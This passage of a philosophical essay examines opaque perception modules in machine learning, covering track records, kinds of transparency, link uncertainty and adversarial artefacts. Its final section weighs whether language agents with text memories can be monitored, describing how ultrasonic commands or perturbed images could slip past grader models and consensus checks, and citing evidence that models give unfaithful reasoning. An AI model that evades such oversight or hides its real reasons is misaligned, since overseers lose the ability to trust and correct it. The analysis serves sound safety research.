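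However, a record covers only the conditions under which someone tested the module. If a module makes no mistakes on 3,000 images chosen at random from those it will process in use, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. If a hospital then buys a different scanner, the calculation no longer applies, and further tests on the old scanner would not help. The fox-and-dog network also had a good record until it processed photographs of dogs taken by wildlife cameras.

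A program with a good track record can also contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same function with two standard cosmology programs, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. Often the only way to check a computation is with another computation, so a program's apparent success may be weak evidence that it is correct.

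The objection is about whether it is acceptable to use a module without understanding it, and people use many things they do not understand. How much a user ought to know probably depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that greater risk calls for both stricter tests of a model against the world and more transparency about how it works. By this standard, a record of accurate results might be enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs but not for one that diagnoses cancer.

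### Four things a developer may know

The sceptical argument treats understanding as one thing, but a developer could know any of the following about a module:

- how people built it, including its circuits, training data, loss function and weights
- what it will output for a given input or type of input
- which mechanism produces the output
- what the signal indicates in the world, such as a disease or a type of camera

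Someone who has all the weights can run the module to find out what it will output for a given input. But this covers only one input at a time and doesn't explain why the module produces that output.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about computer systems. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. According to Creel, a person can have any one of these without the other two.

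A trained network involves two algorithms. Developers know the training algorithm, which a person wrote, but they may not know the algorithm that results from training, even though every weight is available. Creel points out that someone could trace an image through a small network neuron by neuron, predict its label correctly, and still not know why the network was right or how much each neuron contributed.

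Nobody could finish this tracing for a larger network. If a network performs two billion multiplications for each photograph, a person doing one per second without sleeping would need about 63 years. Creel therefore rejects Humphreys's earlier suggestion that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Even a person who checked every step might not see how the steps work together.

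Run transparency is especially important for modules with sensors. In one of Creel's examples, cosmic rays strike a telescope carried by a balloon and change individual bits in its data. Someone who examined only the algorithm and the code would miss this. Colour fringes are similar, since they come from the lens and appear nowhere in the network's code.

### From the model to the world

A developer could have all three of Creel's types of transparency and still not know what a disease-detecting network has found in a patient. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something else. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which can be run with two types of coin on a chessboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. The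 coins end up in separate areas, even though the rule allows a coin to stay where most of its neighbours are of the other type.

The mechanism is completely transparent, but for many years it explained only how segregation could arise. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers also needed evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they move, and limited evidence of this came later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" because it leaves the link between the model and the world in doubt.

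Sullivan also argues that many details of a model do not matter. Two programs can calculate 7 factorial in different ways and both get 5,040, and a climate scientist who needs the number does not have to know which program produced it. Similarly, Schelling's explanation is no better or worse if a computer moves the coins. She concludes that link uncertainty, more than opacity, prevents people from understanding the world through a model.

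Deep Patient, for example, is a network that predicts illnesses, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, from medical records. It is more accurate than competing models, but its developers cannot follow how it reaches its predictions. If Sullivan is right, a full account of its calculations would matter less than evidence about how the patterns it uses relate to the illnesses. According to *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025), Sullivan holds that until researchers reduce the link uncertainty, learned models in general explain only how something could happen.

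Imperceptible signals make it harder to separate the two types of understanding. Researchers could test Schelling's explanation because they knew to look at people's preferences about neighbours. If nobody can say what a network has detected, researchers do not know which facts about patients to collect. They may have to investigate the mechanism, for example by removing or swapping parts of the image, before they can find out what the signal indicates.

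### Signals, noise and artefacts

A developer who has established that a network uses a predictive pattern nobody can see may still be misled by it, because the pattern may come from the way the network or the sensor processes the scene. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) proposes that at least some non-robust features are artefacts, which are regular patterns created by the interaction between an instrument and the world. Unlike random noise, artefacts can be predictive, but people can easily misinterpret them.

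The Doppler effect is one of Buckner's examples. Suppose a train moves at 30 metres a second and sounds a 400 Hz horn. A person on the platform hears about 438 Hz as the train approaches and 368 Hz as it moves away. Without knowing about the effect, the person would conclude that the horn had changed pitch, but a person who knew about it could calculate the train's speed from the two frequencies. Weather forecasters similarly use Doppler shifts to estimate the speed of whatever is approaching.

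Whether an artefact is useful can depend on the task. If a program approximates an abrupt jump in a signal by adding smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. For a signal that jumps from –1 to 1, the sum rises to about 1.18. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but does not remove it. Buckner suggests that the overshoot could help a program find the phases of the beat in a heartbeat recording. But a program that used the same peak to set a pacemaker's voltage would get the wrong value.

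The checkerboard pattern in pictures made by early generative networks is a clear example among learned systems. Researchers traced it to the step size these networks use to build up an image. They could then predict when the pattern would appear and change the design to reduce it.

Buckner recommends that researchers catalogue non-robust features and find out which network designs and training choices produce each type. Another strategy is triangulation, which sociologists use when none of their methods is fully reliable. If several very different methods detect the same feature, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. But a developer who does not know which design choices produce a feature will not know which ones to vary.

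Existing experiments give mixed results on this test. Adversarial examples transfer better between network designs than between training methods, so some non-robust features may be partly artefacts of the training method.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a longer version of Buckner's paper, adds a test of whether researchers can use a feature to change what it predicts. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight seemed to bring on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across a person's vision. He had these auras nowhere else during his stay, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest. But medicine that stopped the aura would not have changed the forest. Buckner contrasts this with a feature that helped researchers change how a protein folds, which would be unlikely to be a mere artefact. He adds that the test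 may be too strict for some sciences.

These tests avoid the assumption that a feature is suspect just because people cannot perceive it. Buckner connects that assumption with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. If that time is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations alone do not explain why people expect later emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice features that helped their ancestors survive. This gives people some reason to trust familiar features, but Buckner points out that it does not show unfamiliar ones are unreliable.

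Calling a feature an artefact is also consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' claim that it predicts the label. Colour fringes, for example, are artefacts of the lens that predict a patch's position. They could help a program check whether someone has cropped a photograph, but a network meant to learn about cats would do better without them.

Buckner's classification has two weaknesses. He equates robust features with those that people can understand, but the race signal in X-rays is probably robust and nobody can describe it. He also calls the combinations of weak features that Goh described robust, when they were useful but non-robust. This makes them less obviously suitable for the "mature science" in which Buckner might keep them.

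### Three cases compared

The table applies the four types of knowledge to a microphone that responds to ultrasonic commands, a network that predicts patients' race from X-rays, and a network trained on the deterministic set of relabelled photographs.

| What a developer may know | Microphone | X-ray network | Network trained on relabelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people built it | Yes | Yes | Yes, including how a program calculated each perturbation |
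| What it will output | Mostly, but the range differs between devices | Its accuracy on several datasets, but not after a change in how staff take X-rays | Its accuracy on ordinary photographs, once someone has measured it |
| Which mechanism produces the output | Yes | Only in part; blurring reduces its accuracy | Only in part; it learned from the perturbations |
| What the signal indicates | Someone is transmitting a command | Disputed | The class of the object, for unknown reasons |

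The microphone shows that developers can know about signals they cannot perceive. Nobody hears the carrier, but an engineer can explain how the microphone recovers the command from it. The engineer does not need to explain how the speech recogniser identifies words, because the recogniser processes the recovered command like any other speech. This is one of the cases in which, as Sullivan argues, some implementation details do not matter.

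Engineers could not at first tell from the circuit diagrams whether microphones mixed frequencies, so Zhang and colleagues had to test them. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that "opacity" can refer either to a property of a system or to the situation of the people who deal with it. The microphones were opaque in the second sense, since the tests changed only what people knew about them.

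Researchers know that the X-ray network's output tends to match patients' self-reported race, but they do not know how a difference between social groups comes to affect the pixels. After a hospital changes how staff position patients, the network should still work if the signal comes from patients' bodies, but its accuracy should fall if the signal comes from the positioning. A developer who does not know what the signal indicates therefore cannot predict how the network will perform after the change, however accurate it has been.

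The sceptical argument is most convincing for the network trained on relabelled photographs. It gave test photographs their correct label far more often than the shifted one, but someone who looked only at the training pictures, in which every dog was labelled "frog", would have expected it to call real dogs frogs. Ilyas and colleagues knew far more about the training set than a developer usually does, because their own program had calculated the patterns that mattered.

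We can infer by elimination that the network learned the right labels from the perturbations, since it could not have learned them from anything else. This is a good reason to believe that a signal exists, but it doesn't tell us what the patterns are or where they come from. They could come from the animals themselves or from the way people photograph them.

### Agents that store their beliefs as text

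Even if a perception module is opaque, the system that uses it might be easier to understand. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) makes this case for language agents, which combine a large language model with files that record the agent's observations, beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. A program has the language model summarise the agent's observations, stores the summary as a belief, then has the model plan from the stored beliefs and goals.

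Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town populated by agents whose goals are written in files. One of them, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day persuading the other residents to vote for him. Anyone who reads his files can find out why. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that people could detect and stop a dangerous agent of this type more easily than one whose goals are hidden in a network's weights.

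The residents of Smallville receive their observations as text, whereas a robot in a real kitchen would need a perception module to write that text. Suppose the robot stores the belief "The pan is empty" and plans to put the pan in a cupboard when the pan is actually full of hot oil. A reader of the text can check that the plan makes sense given the belief, and so can trace the mistake to the belief instead of the planning. But the text does not show whether the pan is empty or what in the image led the module to write that it was.

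Saving the image next to the sentence would expose some mistakes. If the module describes a perturbed photograph of a panda as a dog, a person who looks at both will notice. An ultrasonic command is harder to catch this way, because the saved recording would agree with the stored sentence even though the owner never spoke. The sentence might be "My owner asked me to unlock the door", and the recording would contain a voice saying those words.

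The module can also write a correct sentence for an unreliable reason. If it writes "This is a fox" because of a trace left by a wildlife camera, and the image does show a fox, a reader could not tell from the file that the module might fail with another camera.

Some information may also bypass the text. Voxtral passes sound to its language model as vectors, and Ramos and colleagues found traces of cameras and file compression in the vectors that image encoders produce. If a planner received such vectors along with the stored sentences, the vectors could influence a plan without appearing in any file. To rule this out, a developer would have to build the agent so that plans depend only on the text.

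That restriction could make the agent less capable. A commenter on the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted on the AI Alignment Forum points out that people can plan with everything encoded in their brains, whereas a language agent has only what is in its files. The commenter asks how much of a person's beliefs text can capture, and why the paper does not discuss attacks on the underlying model.

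Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest safeguards such as having a second language model grade each plan for danger, or acting only if ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. These checks would not catch a false belief that all the models share. A grader that reads "The pan is empty" would have no basis for rating a plan to move it as dangerous. Ten copies of the same vision model would make the same mistake about the same image, and different models may make it too, because perturbations often transfer between models. An independent sensor, such as a thermometer or a scale under the pan, would be a better check.

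Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss evidence that language models can give unfaithful reasons. In a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, a hint in the prompt changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply does not apply to perception, because a developer can write a neutral prompt but cannot control everything that reaches the camera. An adversarial perturbation works like a biased prompt that nobody notices. The GPT-4 result covers only written prompts and a single model from 2023.

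In another of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's examples, an agent in charge of a deep-sea mining vehicle encounters an unknown form of intelligent life that the mining harms. They think the agent could reason about the creatures under a description such as "new lifeform". They accept that it might carry on mining, as a person might, but expect it would still give its reasons in words. This assumes that the perception module reports the creatures. If the module wrote "loose sediment" instead, the agent's reasons for continuing would be clear and its plan would follow from its beliefs, but those beliefs would be wrong and its files would contain no sign of the creatures.

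Their best reply is that people are in the same position. They distinguish a person's beliefs, desires and plans from the subpersonal processes that produce them, such as neural activity. Nobody can read the neurons of a driver who brakes for a pedestrian, but "she saw someone step into the road" is still a good explanation of why she braked. They write that language agents may not do much to explain the inner workings of networks, but "provide a way for us to skirt these issues". Requiring an account of how an agent recognised a pedestrian would hold the agent to a standard that no human driver meets.

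This is a good defence of the claim that beliefs and goals can explain an agent's actions, but it is less convincing as a reason to trust the beliefs. People have similar senses, so they know roughly when to doubt a witness, for example if it was dark or the witness was far away. They don't know when to doubt a network that can fail because of a change too small for them to see. Someone who reads an agent's beliefs would need separate tests of its perception module to know when those beliefs are doubtful.
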